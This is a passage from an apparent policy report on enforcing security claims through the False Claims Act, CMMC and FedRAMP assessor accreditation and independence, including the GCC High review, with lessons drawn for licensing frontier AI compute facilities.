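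The case appears to be unresolved as of early December 2026. Managers have more to fear from a conviction than from a settlement, because a convicted individual can go to prison, while the company usually pays a settlement. FedRAMP already required outside checks, but the allegations suggest that a manager who controls what the auditors see may still be able to mislead them.

### How much the Act deters

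The settlements look small compared with the contracts. Georgia Tech paid less than 3% of the more than $30 million it received under the two contracts. The National Law Review's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Cybersecurity Trial and Settlement* gives the value of Aerojet's contracts from 2013 to 2015 as $2.6 billion, and Aerojet paid about a third of 1% of that. Comparing the settlements with contract value exaggerates the leniency, though, because the government did receive the research and the rocket engines.

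It is fairer to compare these payments with what a company saves by neglecting security. Half of Georgia Tech's payment was restitution, so it paid twice the loss that the settlement assigned to the government. Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, paid $9.8 million, about 2.3 times the $4.3 million that was restitution. Suppose a company saves $1 million by skipping its security work and would pay $2 million if caught. Lying would be profitable on average if the chance of being caught were below one half. If the company had to pay full triple damages, or $3 million, the threshold would fall to one third.

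The actual chance is probably far below either figure. Nine settlements in a year is very few for so large an industry. More cases are on the way but not yet public, because whistleblowers' complaints stay sealed while the government investigates. Julie Bracker, the lawyer who brought the Georgia Tech and Penn State cases, told Report on Research Compliance that her firm had more than a dozen cybersecurity cases under seal and was investigating another dozen. Companies also face costs beyond the settlement, including legal fees that can exceed it and the possible loss of future contracts. These costs lower the threshold, but they seem unlikely to lower it enough to deter a company that decides purely on the odds.

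Most companies do not calculate that coldly, and the Act probably works better on individuals. An official who has to sign an affirmation and has heard of MORSE may well ask the security staff a few more questions first. Companies can also reduce what they pay by disclosing violations themselves. Aero Turbine, a California contractor, and its private equity owner together paid $1.75 million after voluntarily disclosing violations, and the government gave them credit for cooperating, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*.

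False Claims Act cases are also slow. The whistleblower sued Aerojet in 2015, and the company settled in 2022. Raytheon's alleged failures began in 2015, and it paid in 2025. By the time a case ends, the managers responsible may have left and the company may have a new owner. Ingersoll Rand, which bought ILC Dover in June 2024, told Starks that it had brought the business into compliance by October of that year. If so, it took four months to fix problems that had allegedly gone neglected for about six years. If a careless operator exposed an AI model, the model would be obsolete long before a penalty that took ten years to arrive.

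Insiders started all eight cases in the table, and most of those whose jobs are known worked in security or information technology. Relying on insiders works well when security staff know about a problem and cannot get it fixed. It does little at companies where nobody has looked for problems, and the inspector general's audits suggest that many contractors had not looked. At a frontier AI company, the employees who could expose a false security claim may own shares worth far more than the $851,000 that the MORSE whistleblower received, and those shares could lose much of their value in a scandal.

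### The challenge to whistleblower suits

Whistleblower suits brought in more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion that the government recovered under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2025, but they may be unconstitutional. Opponents argue that the Constitution gives the president the power to enforce federal law, and that these suits let private people use it without answering to him. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida accepted a version of this argument in *Zafirov*, ruling that whistleblowers act as government officers without being properly appointed.

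The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit unanimously threw out that decision on September 1, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026), but it sent the case back for the trial judge to consider two other arguments about presidential power. The defendants had until November 30 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Defendants in two other appeals have raised the same objections, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

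Every appeals court to rule on the constitutionality of whistleblower suits has so far upheld them. The Supreme Court may be less sympathetic. According to Seyfarth, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2023 that the suits inhabit "something of a constitutional twilight zone", and Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the Court should consider the question in a suitable case. If the Court struck the suits down, the Justice Department could still bring its own cases. It opened 401 investigations in fiscal 2025, while whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits. Losing whistleblower suits would probably hurt cybersecurity enforcement more than those numbers imply, because outsiders can rarely see a violation.

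### An operator that sells the government nothing

Even if whistleblower suits survive, the Act may not reach an operator that lies to get a compute license. It covers false claims on federal money and knowing failures to pay money owed to the United States, but the operator is asking for permission and may never bill the government. Tripled damages would not help either, because the government would have no financial loss to multiply.

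A prosecutor who argued that the license itself is government property would probably fail. In *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a state's unissued video poker licenses were not property under the federal mail fraud law. A federal appeals court has rejected another possible argument, that an operator who hid a violation avoided paying the fine for it. In *United States ex rel. Simoneaux v. E.I. duPont de Nemours* (2016), a whistleblower accused the chemical company of failing to report a toxic leak, and the court held that a company does not owe a penalty until the government has imposed it.

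Many AI companies sell to federal agencies, and the Act covers those sales. But a false security claim would create liability only if it affected the government's decision to pay, and a contract for office chatbots may not cover how the company protects its model weights. The facility's owner may also be a separate company with no federal customers. The government could partly address these problems by including the license's security terms in every contract it signs with an AI developer, but this would work only while the developer wanted federal business.

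A license fee could make the Act apply. Suppose every operator owed $10 million a year, and operators that met a higher security level received a $4 million discount. An operator that knowingly claimed the discount without meeting the level would have avoided paying $4 million it owed, and could be liable for $12 million plus penalties. A licensing law would do better to set its own penalties for lying about security, because this route is indirect and $12 million would not deter the owner of a site worth billions.

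### What a licensing law could use instead

The general false-statements statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, already provides some protection. Anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a material false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. The statute does not require a claim for money, so it would cover a license application. But prosecutors have to prove the lie beyond reasonable doubt, and carelessness is not enough. Only the government can bring a case, and people who report violations receive no reward. Fines for an organization are generally capped at $500,000 unless the crime caused a larger loss or produced a larger gain.

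The charges in the Hillmer case would be harder to use against a licensee. The major fraud statute applies to federal contracts and other federal aid worth at least $1 million, and the obstruction statute mainly protects audits of organizations that receive federal money. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, which raises the same problem as the poker licenses.

Nuclear regulation is a better model because it also involves licensing a small number of dangerous sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant operators to give it information that is complete and accurate in every important respect. It can penalize an operator for inaccurate information without proving a deliberate lie, and it can revoke a license obtained with a material false statement. A similar rule for compute licenses would cover contractors who never checked their claims as well as those who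 lied, which matters because the audits found far more neglect than fabrication.

A licensing law could also set penalties large enough to deter false security claims. MORSE left its score uncorrected for about 330 days after the consultant's warning. At the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act's maximum of $1 million a day, it could have owed about $330 million instead of $4.6 million. A penalty of that size would ruin a small contractor, but the owner of a frontier facility could pay it and would still find the loss significant. Daily penalties also give an operator a reason to correct a false statement quickly, whereas liability under the False Claims Act depends on the number of invoices and the size of the loss. The law should still protect operators that promptly report their own mistakes, because otherwise they would have a reason to hide them.

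Large penalties would also make it possible to pay whistleblowers well. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays people 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Because the agency brings the case, this arrangement avoids the constitutional objection to private lawsuits. But if the agency decides not to act, there is no case. The Justice Department declined to join the Aerojet case in 2018 and began supporting the whistleblower only in 2021, according to Hinckley Allen's *The Future of DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative After Aerojet*. Under an SEC-style program, that case might have ended in 2018. An agency responsible for a few dozen facilities would have fewer tips to sort through, but it could also be closer to the companies it regulates and more reluctant to embarrass them.

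If private assessors check the facilities, the law also has to deal with assessors who lie. Under the False Claims Act, a company can be liable for causing somebody else's false claim. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machining business, paid $421,234 over allegations that poor protection of technical drawings had caused false claims in its customers' defense work, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. The same reasoning could apply to an assessor that knowingly passed a failing contractor, but only where federal money was at stake. Nuclear rules directly forbid contractors and consultants, as well as plant operators, to submit information they know is wrong. A licensing law could copy that rule and extend it to reckless assessments. Extending it to honest mistakes would be riskier, because few firms would want to assess a site whose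 loss could cost more than the firm is worth.

An assessor's approval could also make it harder to punish the operator. An operator that passed an outside assessment can say it sincerely believed it was compliant, and under *SuperValu* a sincere belief is a strong defense. The government would then have to show that the operator misled the assessor or knew the assessor was wrong. Requiring operators to give assessors complete and accurate information, and to keep a record of what they provided, would make either easier to prove.

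## How private assessors are accredited and what their findings decide

An assessor's approval can help a company defend itself if it is accused of lying, so it matters who accredited the assessor and how carefully. It also matters whether the assessor or the government makes the final decision. A CMMC assessor (a C3PAO) issues the certificate, while a FedRAMP assessor supplies evidence and government officials decide.

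### Who authorizes a C3PAO

The program office in charge of CMMC sits under the Pentagon's chief information officer. It sets the requirements for assessors, monitors the Cyber AB and can review its decisions, according to eCFR's *Government Roles and Responsibilities*. It leaves the choice of assessors to the Cyber AB, and the CMMC rule allows only one accreditation body at a time.

The Cyber AB must meet some of the conditions it applies to others. According to eCFR's *Accreditation Body*, it must pass a foreign-ownership review, have DIBCAC assess its network every three years and show the program office its plans for raising revenue. It must also comply with ISO/IEC 17011, an international standard for organizations that accredit others. Until it complies, it can only "authorize" C3PAOs, not accredit them. This makes little difference to a contractor, because an authorized C3PAO can issue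 the same certificates. A C3PAO has 27 months after authorization to meet ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, so it may certify companies for more than two years before meeting that standard.

A candidate firm had to meet 12 requirements when the Pentagon's inspector general examined the process for DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025). The Cyber AB was responsible for ten of them:

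- The firm applied, paid an application fee and later an activation fee, and sat for an interview about its operations.
- It showed proof of insurance and set up a process for appeals.
- It passed a background check on its finances and a review of foreign ownership, control or influence.
- It signed an agreement and a code of professional conduct.
- It hired or contracted with a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead, who watches over the assessment team's work.

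The Pentagon handled the other two. Its program office ran its own background check, looking for links between the firm's people and foreign adversaries, financial crime or cybersecurity fraud. DIBCAC then assessed the firm's network against the same 110 requirements the firm would later apply to contractors.

The current rule gives the government a larger role in the ownership review. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency studies the firm's foreign ties, and the program office decides whether those ties disqualify the firm, according to eCFR's *CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*. The firm must report any change within 15 business days, and it loses its authorization if the change is disqualifying.

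DIBCAC's assessment is probably the hardest step, because a candidate must meet all 110 requirements to pass. In December 2022 DIBCAC found that one candidate had not adequately implemented 23 of them. The firm had never done the risk assessments the standard requires. Passing shows only that a firm can protect its own network, and whether it can assess another company's depends on the people it sends.

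### How individual assessors qualify

Assessors first qualify as "certified professionals", who can advise companies and help with assessments. To become certified assessors, they take another course and exam and undergo a background investigation. They also need a recognized professional qualification, three years of cybersecurity experience and one year of assessment or audit work, according to eCFR's *CMMC Certified Assessor (CCA)*. A lead assessor needs five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. The certification lasts three years.

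A subsidiary of the Cyber AB used to run this training and testing. According to GAO, the Cyber AB announced in December 2025 that it was transferring the job to ISACA, a professional certification association, and the transfer was due to finish in April 2026. This change means that separate organizations certify individuals and accredit firms, so each is more likely to notice the other's mistakes.

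The experience requirements for assessors are general. Three years spent securing office networks would count in full, although an assessor would learn little from that work about how model weights move through a training cluster. A compute licensing scheme would therefore need its own qualifications for assessors.

### From the visit to the certificate

At least two certified assessors, including a lead assessor, carry out a Level 2 assessment. They follow NIST SP 800-171A, a companion guide that breaks each of the 110 requirements into smaller points and gives three ways to check them: examining documents, interviewing staff and testing systems.

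According to the guide, a company meets the requirement to disable unused accounts only if it has defined a period of inactivity and disables accounts after that period. An assessor might read the policy, ask an administrator how it works, and then search the list of accounts for one that has been idle for months. A company that disables unused accounts promptly but has never defined a period would fail the requirement.

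A certified assessor who was not on the assessment team checks the results before the C3PAO uploads them to a Pentagon database. The upload includes a list of the evidence files and a digital fingerprint of each, according to CustomsMobile, which reproduces the rule. An investigator can later use the fingerprints to tell whether anyone has altered a file.

A company that meets all 110 requirements receives final status. One with a few minor gaps can receive conditional status, but a C3PAO has to confirm its repairs within 180 days, according to CustomsMobile. If the company misses the deadline, its conditional status expires. The second check covers only the requirements the company had missed, so the assessor would not notice if the company had stopped meeting any of the others.

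Until the next visit three years later, the Pentagon is back to relying on self-attestation, in the form of the company's annual affirmation.

A company that disagrees with its result appeals first to the C3PAO. Either side can then appeal to the Cyber AB, whose decision is final. Because companies don't appeal when they pass, this process protects them from assessors who are too strict but does not correct assessors who are too lenient.

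To catch wrongful passes, the program office can investigate any certificate it has reason to doubt, including on a tip from someone who knows the company's security, and it can send DIBCAC to assess the company. If DIBCAC finds that the company does not meet the requirements, its result overrides the certificate. But the rule does not list routine rechecks of certified companies among DIBCAC's duties, so a wrongful pass may stand until someone reports a problem.

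During the current suspension, contracting officers may require only self-assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), so these certificates have little effect. The rule that sets up the chain of authority has not been repealed.

### How FedRAMP approves its assessors

FedRAMP shares the job of vetting assessors with an outside accreditor, the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA). A2LA checks each firm every year and reassesses it fully every two years, according to FedRAMP (2026). FedRAMP then grants the firm its own "recognition" and accepts assessments only from recognized firms.

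FedRAMP withdraws a firm's recognition as soon as A2LA reports that the firm's accreditation has lapsed. A second revocation is permanent. FedRAMP also treats work by unqualified staff as invalid. Firms must report a change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours, while C3PAOs have 15 business days.

A rule introduced in 2026 requires FedRAMP assessors to complete at least two assessments every two years. This keeps firms from holding a recognition they never use and gives FedRAMP recent work to judge them by. In a compute licensing system with a few dozen facilities and several competing assessors, a good firm might struggle to meet the same requirement.

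### Who decides under FedRAMP

On FedRAMP's older route, known as Rev5, a cloud company first needs a federal agency to sponsor it. An assessor plans and carries out the tests, then writes a report on the weaknesses it found, usually with a recommendation. An agency official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and, if so, signs an authorization to use the service. FedRAMP then reviews the package and decides whether to certify the service so that other agencies can reuse the work. Afterwards the company regularly reports new weaknesses to its agency customers, and an assessor returns each year.

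FedRAMP relied on sponsoring agencies to review companies' assessments because it lacked the staff and money to do it all itself, according to ExecutiveGov's *FedRAMP Proposes Program Certification Framework for Cloud Providers*. A company's access to the whole federal market therefore depended on finding one agency with time to spare. Some companies paid for the process and then lost their sponsors when agencies cut staff and budgets.

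The 20x route does not require a sponsor. FedRAMP decides whether to certify the service, and each agency still decides whether to use it. According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path*, the program will stop accepting Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and plans to open 20x to Class D, the most demanding class, that same year. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026) predicts that Rev5 status will end altogether by the end of 2028. Most certified services still hold Rev5 certification, so agencies will rely on two kinds of evidence for the next two years.

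### What 20x changed for assessors

FedRAMP announced its new direction in March 2025, ran pilots over the following year and opened 20x widely in June 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). A 2011 memorandum had built the program around third-party assessment. The legal basis for changing the assessor's role is the later FedRAMP Authorization Act, which made FedRAMP itself responsible for assessing services and allowed it to use independent assessors for help, as FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains. FedRAMP can also assess a service without a private firm, but FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) calls that option "extremely rare".

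Under the new rules, an assessor has to verify that a company did what it documented, and then validate that the measure works. Suppose a cloud company states that it cuts off departing employees' access within an hour. The assessor verifies this by inspecting the software that is supposed to close the accounts, and can then validate it by taking a list of people who left and checking when each of them lost access. FedRAMP tells assessors to examine the technical measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, rather than rely only on documents or screenshots.

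The assessor's conclusions now carry less formal weight, even though the testing is supposed to go deeper. On the 20x route, assessors no longer write a separate report or make an overall recommendation, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. They give their findings to the cloud company, which includes them in its package for FedRAMP. Assessors must check that the company did not improperly change the findings, and FedRAMP expects them to take part in its review and explain their concerns. Agencies that sponsor a service on the older route may still ask for a traditional report.

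Dropping the recommendation makes it harder for an official to approve a service just because the assessor recommended it. Sending the findings through the company seems less wise, because the company has the most to gain from softening them and the assessor who is supposed to object works for it. A C3PAO, by contrast, uploads its results directly to the Pentagon. A compute license could combine these two features, with the assessor making no recommendation and sending its findings straight to the licensing agency.

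FedRAMP has also told assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", meaning requirements that are not in its written rules. This protects companies from an assessor's personal preferences, but it could cause trouble at a frontier compute facility, where an assessor may notice a serious weakness that no rule covers. FedRAMP's guidance partly allows for this by asking assessors to describe any risks that matter to customers, so they can report such a weakness even if they cannot demand a repair.

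| | CMMC Level 2 | FedRAMP Rev5, with a sponsor | FedRAMP 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the assessor | Cyber AB | A2LA and FedRAMP | A2LA and FedRAMP |
| What the assessor produces | Assessment results and a certificate | Findings, usually with a recommendation | Findings without a recommendation |
| How the findings reach the government | The assessor uploads them | The company and assessor work with the agency | The company includes them in its package |
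| Who certifies | The C3PAO | FedRAMP, after an agency authorizes the service | FedRAMP |

### Who answers for a wrong decision

When CMMC assessments are mandatory, a contracting officer looks up a company's status in a database. The officer does not have to understand the assessment and cannot overlook a missing certificate for a favorite supplier, although senior officials can grant waivers. This is an advantage for a department with tens of thousands of contractors to check. Companies also know in advance what they need to win a contract.

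If a certified company is found to have had poor security, it is hard to say who should have prevented it. The contracting officer relied on the certificate, the C3PAO relied on what the company showed it, and the program office trusted the Cyber AB, which had authorized the C3PAO. All of them may have followed the rules. The C3PAO can lose its authorization, but no public official decided that this company was safe enough.

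Under FedRAMP, an official decides whether to approve a service. Congress can ask the official to explain the decision, and the official can demand more evidence or refuse a service that the assessor recommended. The official may also know things the assessor does not, such as intelligence that hackers have been targeting the company. But an agency that badly wants a service has its own reasons to approve it. An overworked official may also sign whatever the assessor recommends, in which case the assessor has made the decision without having to answer for it.

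Leaving the decision to officials improves accountability only if they have the time and knowledge to disagree with an assessor. FedRAMP struggled to give its reviewers both for hundreds of services. An agency that licensed a few dozen facilities could assign several people to read every assessment closely.

A compute license would also raise a legal problem that matters less in government purchasing. The Pentagon can set terms for companies that want its contracts, but an operator would need a license to run its own facility. If a private firm could close the facility by refusing a certificate, the operator might argue that Congress had unlawfully given regulatory power to a private party. Having a government official make the final decision would weaken that argument considerably.

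### The inspector general's audit of C3PAOs

A C3PAO's certificate determines whether a contractor meets the security requirements, so the process for choosing C3PAOs has to be reliable. The Pentagon's inspector general audited that process between September 2023 and September 2024. The auditors randomly selected 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized when the audit began and read their application files.

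All 11 had met ten of the 12 requirements. The auditors found these problems with the other two:

- For two firms, the Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of professional conduct. Its chief executive said the documents might have gone missing during a move to a new computer system in June 2022. Without them, the auditors wrote, the Cyber AB could not enforce the code by ending a firm's authorization.
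- For four firms, it had not verified that the quality control lead held the required certification. The chief executive said the Cyber AB had not strictly enforced this because it did not believe the leads needed technical skills. The program office said it had explained the requirement aloud, but nobody had put it in writing.
- For all 11 firms, it had not adequately verified that the firm had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead.

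The third problem was how the Cyber AB verified employment. If a firm said a person was on its staff, the Cyber AB asked for the person's work email address and checked whether it matched the firm's usual format. It accepted seven assessors and ten quality control leads this way. The auditors pointed out that a former employee's address may still work if nobody deletes it, and that an address doesn't show what job a person does. The Cyber AB had read the contracts of the four assessors and one quality control lead who were contractors, and the auditors were satisfied with those checks.

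These were failures of paperwork and verification, though an organization that verifies other people's claims should not have accepted an email address as proof of employment. The auditors did not report that any of the 11 firms lacked qualified people, or that any had passed a contractor that should have failed. With a sample of 11, they also could not say how common each problem was among all 48.

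### Checking DIBCAC's own assessments

The auditors also watched DIBCAC assess three candidate firms, the step that involves the most technical judgment. They had planned to watch four assessments, but DIBCAC thought the fourth firm had misunderstood the requirements and was not ready. DIBCAC judged each of the three firms against 110 requirements, and the auditors disagreed with only two of the 330 judgments.

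Both disputes concerned inactive accounts. One candidate, a firm with two employees, had not defined how long an account could be inactive before it was disabled. DIBCAC passed it, reasoning that such a small firm would probably never need to disable one. Another candidate disabled individual accounts after 90 days of inactivity but had no process for group accounts, which several people share. It also passed, because DIBCAC considered group accounts forbidden. The auditors replied that neither the standard nor Pentagon guidance forbids them.

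DIBCAC's parent agency later admitted the mistake about the two-person firm. It defended the other decision, arguing that the candidate's Google cloud system had no built-in group accounts and that sharing a password would break the provider's terms of service. The auditors said the agency had not given them documents to support this.

Although the agreement rate was above 99%, two of the three firms should have failed by the auditors' reading, because a candidate cannot miss even one requirement. An ordinary contractor with the same gap would have lost one point out of 110 and could have received conditional status. A strict pass mark makes the result very sensitive to small differences in interpretation, even among experienced government assessors. A compute license that required a perfect result would have the same weakness, and each disputed point could idle an expensive site.

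The inspector general's hotline received three complaints after the office announced the audit. One alleged, among other things, that DIBCAC had no appeals process. The auditors confirmed that part, although DIBCAC set up a formal process in November 2023. They also confirmed that the Cyber AB had missed a contractual deadline of April 30, 2023, for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17011. The Pentagon had since rewritten the contract to move the deadline to December 2026 at the earliest. The auditors found no evidence for the third complaint, which accused DIBCAC of making a candidate download restricted documents about its cloud provider.

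### What the Pentagon accepted and what remains open

The auditors traced the failures to the Pentagon's chief information officer, who had no process for confirming that the Cyber AB authorized only firms that met every requirement. Program officials told the auditors that they did not plan to create one and intended to rely on the Cyber AB's compliance with ISO/IEC 17011.

The auditors objected that the standard would cover only the Cyber AB, although the program office and DIBCAC also carry out parts of the process. The Cyber AB was also authorizing firms years before it had to comply with the standard. The acting chief information officer replied that the office already oversaw the Cyber AB's contract and spoke with it regularly. The auditors could not verify this oversight, and program officials said they did not review the authorization records for accuracy and completeness.

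The Pentagon partially agreed with all ten recommendations, but the auditors considered its answers to five inadequate. Eight remain open, according to the federal government's public listing of inspector general reports.

| Recommendation | The Pentagon's answer | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Create a quality assurance process for the whole authorization process | The ISO standard and existing contract oversight cover this | Yes |
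| 2.a. Confirm that every C3PAO has signed the agreement and code | The Cyber AB says it now has them all | Yes |
| 2.b. Set a formal certification requirement for quality control leads | The 2024 rule already requires a certified assessor in the role | No |
| 2.c. Verify the quality control leads at authorized firms | The Cyber AB will check when it reauthorizes them | Yes |
| 2.d. Check employment records at candidate firms | The Pentagon cannot require permanent employees | Yes |
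| 2.e. Check employment records at authorized firms | The same answer | Yes |
| 3.a. Recheck every requirement at reauthorization | Reauthorization follows the same steps as the first authorization | Yes |
| 3.b. Make firms report changes immediately | A contract change will require timely reports | Yes |
| 3.c. Clarify the guide's treatment of group accounts | The NIST standard is already clear | Yes |
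| 4. Retest inactive accounts at every authorized C3PAO | DIBCAC will review a quarter of its assessments from the past two years | No |

The Pentagon's answer on employment records did not address what the auditors had asked for. They wanted the Cyber AB to confirm that the people a C3PAO named worked there, in the roles the firm had described. Payroll records or a signed contract would have been enough, so C3PAOs would not have had to hire permanent staff.

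The auditors close a recommendation only after they see documents proving the work is complete, so one can stay open even after some changes have been made. In late 2024 the program office said that every C3PAO would need reauthorization before beginning assessments under the new rule. The Cyber AB stopped displaying authorized firms in its public directory until January 2, 2025, and began listing only individual assessors who met the new requirements. These changes may well have fixed some of the gaps in the 11 files. But the recommendation for a quality assurance process, which addressed the cause of those gaps, is still open almost two years after the audit.

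## Assessors paid by the companies they assess

Even if the Cyber AB kept perfect records, contractors would still choose their CMMC assessors, pay them and decide whether to hire them again. Companies seeking FedRAMP authorization do the same. Assessors may therefore lose business if they find many problems and gain it if they are known for finding few.

Most assessors probably try to be honest even though the companies they assess pay them, and they value their reputations. We can't learn from the written rules how much payment biases their findings. A well-documented dispute over a Microsoft product and a large experiment with pollution auditors in India provide better evidence.

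### Four kinds of independence

An assessor can be independent of a company in one way and not in another, so a license that simply required "independent" assessors would leave a lot open. There are at least four kinds:

- Independence of ownership means that neither firm owns part of the other, nobody controls both, and the people doing the assessment have no financial stake in the company.
- Independence of advice means that the assessor did not help design, build or prepare the security it is assessing.
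- Independence of payment means that the company does not choose the assessor or control its fee.
- Independence of future business means that the assessor's later income does not depend on whether the company liked the result.

A rule about fees does not stop a company from taking future business away from an assessor after a bad report. Even if the company paid in advance, so that it could not withhold the fee, it could still hire a different assessor the next year or drop the original one from unrelated work.

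### What the conflict rules cover

CMMC's rules are most specific about assessors who have advised the companies they assess. eCFR's *§ 170.8 Accreditation Body* requires anyone who helped a company prepare for a CMMC assessment to wait three years before taking part in assessing it. For six years, a C3PAO must also keep its client contracts and the names of organizations it advised, according to eCFR's *§ 170.9 CMMC Third-Party Assessment Organizations (C3PAOs)*, so an investigator could trace old connections. But a CMMC certificate also lasts three years, so a consultant who prepared a company for its 2026 assessment could carry out the 2029 renewal and judge security measures they had recommended.

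Apart from the foreign-ownership review, CMMC deals with ownership through a general duty on assessors to avoid anything that could create an actual or perceived conflict of interest, and to disclose conflicts to the Cyber AB in writing. The whole program relies on companies paying their own assessors, which a literal reading of this duty might forbid. ISO/IEC 17020 adds that commercial and financial pressure must not compromise assessors' impartiality. None of these rules stops an assessor from earning most of its income from a single client.

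The accreditation body has also had conflicts of interest. A critic quoted in Nextgov's *DOD's Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021) objected that its board members could sell CMMC advice while the body decided which assessors stayed in business. A contractor unhappy with its assessor could hire a board member with power over that assessor as a consultant. The current rule requires board members and staff to disclose conflicts to the Pentagon and bars them from CMMC work for a year after they leave.

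Enforcement depends heavily on people reporting problems. The Cyber AB investigates complaints and tells the Pentagon within 72 hours of opening a case, according to its *Complaint Process*. A company that got an easy pass is unlikely to file a complaint, just as it is unlikely to appeal.

FedRAMP's rules are similar. An assessor must be independent of any cloud provider it assesses and must report foreign interests every year, according to a summary of the standards on the legal site LexBlog (2023). A firm that advised a provider cannot then assess it, according to *FedRAMP 3PAOs*, a guide from the audit firm Linford & Co. *What a 3PAO Does and How to Choose One for FedRAMP Authorization*, from the vendor Knox Systems, puts the waiting period at two years.

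FedRAMP's 2026 guidance loosens this a little. It lets assessors "offer advice that improves security or reporting" while they work, provided they keep enough distance to challenge the company and report disagreements plainly. This is sensible, because an assessor who finds a weakness should be able to explain how to fix it. But FedRAMP assessors return every year, so an assessment firm may end up judging its own advice from the year before.

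| Kind of independence | CMMC | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Foreign-ownership review, and a general duty to avoid and disclose conflicts | Annual report of foreign interests, and a general duty to be independent |
| Advice | Three-year wait | Wait of two years, according to Knox Systems |
| Payment | The company chooses and pays; only general duties apply | The company chooses and pays; only general duties apply |
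| Future business | Only general duties apply | Only general duties apply |

### Five years of review for Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a set of Microsoft cloud services, including email and Teams, for sensitive government information. In 2026, ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review of it from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

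Microsoft hired an outside assessor, as FedRAMP required, and the Justice Department then did its own evaluation. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the department's deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High, and the department soon began using it. FedRAMP listed the product on its public marketplace as "in process" and received the application for review that April.

The reviewers soon noticed that they had no adequate data-flow diagrams, which trace information from one server to the next and mark where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Without one, a reviewer cannot tell where a hacker could intercept readable data. Microsoft said that drawing one for every service was too challenging, so FedRAMP suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where encryption began and ended. FedRAMP supplied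 a template, but reviewers said that the diagrams they got back never had enough detail and that Amazon and Google routinely provided such detail.

In 2020, Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors that Microsoft had hired, privately told FedRAMP that it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed for a proper assessment, according to a former FedRAMP reviewer. Both still recommended Microsoft's product, ProPublica reported. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share criticism confidentially if they were unwilling to put it in official reports or raise it with clients. It later put Kratos, which had replaced Coalfire, on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should be pushing Microsoft harder.

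In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government cloud that FedRAMP had already authorized. That October, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review of GCC High and told Microsoft it would have to start again. The staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but they still did not have the diagrams.

Microsoft and the Justice Department fought the decision. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's John Bergin argued that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" the findings of the department and the assessor, and Rogers backed him. Bergin later told ProPublica that FedRAMP approves the assessors, so it should have taken any complaint about the assessment to Kratos. He has a point, because a company that hires an approved assessor can reasonably expect the government to give the result some weight. But Microsoft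 was using a report it had paid for to argue against further scrutiny.

A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at other evidence, but finished reviewing only Exchange Online and Teams. It found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly the company fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks.

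By then other agencies and defense contractors such as Boeing were using the product. The Pentagon required contractors' cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft had marketed GCC High as meeting them before FedRAMP authorized it.

The review also missed Microsoft's use of engineers in China, which no diagram would have shown. In 2025 Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that such engineers helped maintain the department's Microsoft cloud systems, despite the department's rule against using foreign staff for this work. Microsoft used the same arrangement for GCC High. The security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, although the company says it told officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice.

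### The replies from Microsoft, Kratos and the GSA

Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and has met the conditions of the authorization. It blames the dispute over diagrams on FedRAMP, which had no standard for drawing them. As a result, Bergin said, "there was always something missing". Microsoft also says that it knew of no private conversations between its assessors and FedRAMP, and that FedRAMP never sent it the 2024 team's criticisms.

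Kratos stands by its recommendation and "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required, and that its talks with FedRAMP were ordinary cooperation. It disagreed with the corrective action plan but gave some assessors more training. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High. It said that auditors face no built-in conflict under this system as long as they act ethically and do the work their contracts require. It also said that an assessor with concerns should state them in a formal finding, so that the company has a chance to fix the problem.

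The account of what the assessors said privately comes from a former reviewer, and one of the two firms denies it. The evidence that FedRAMP was unhappy with Kratos's work is firmer, because Kratos acknowledged the corrective action.

### How much payment explains

The assessors probably shared their doubts with FedRAMP privately because the companies they assessed were paying them. FedRAMP would hardly have needed a confidential channel if it had trusted assessors to put everything in their reports.

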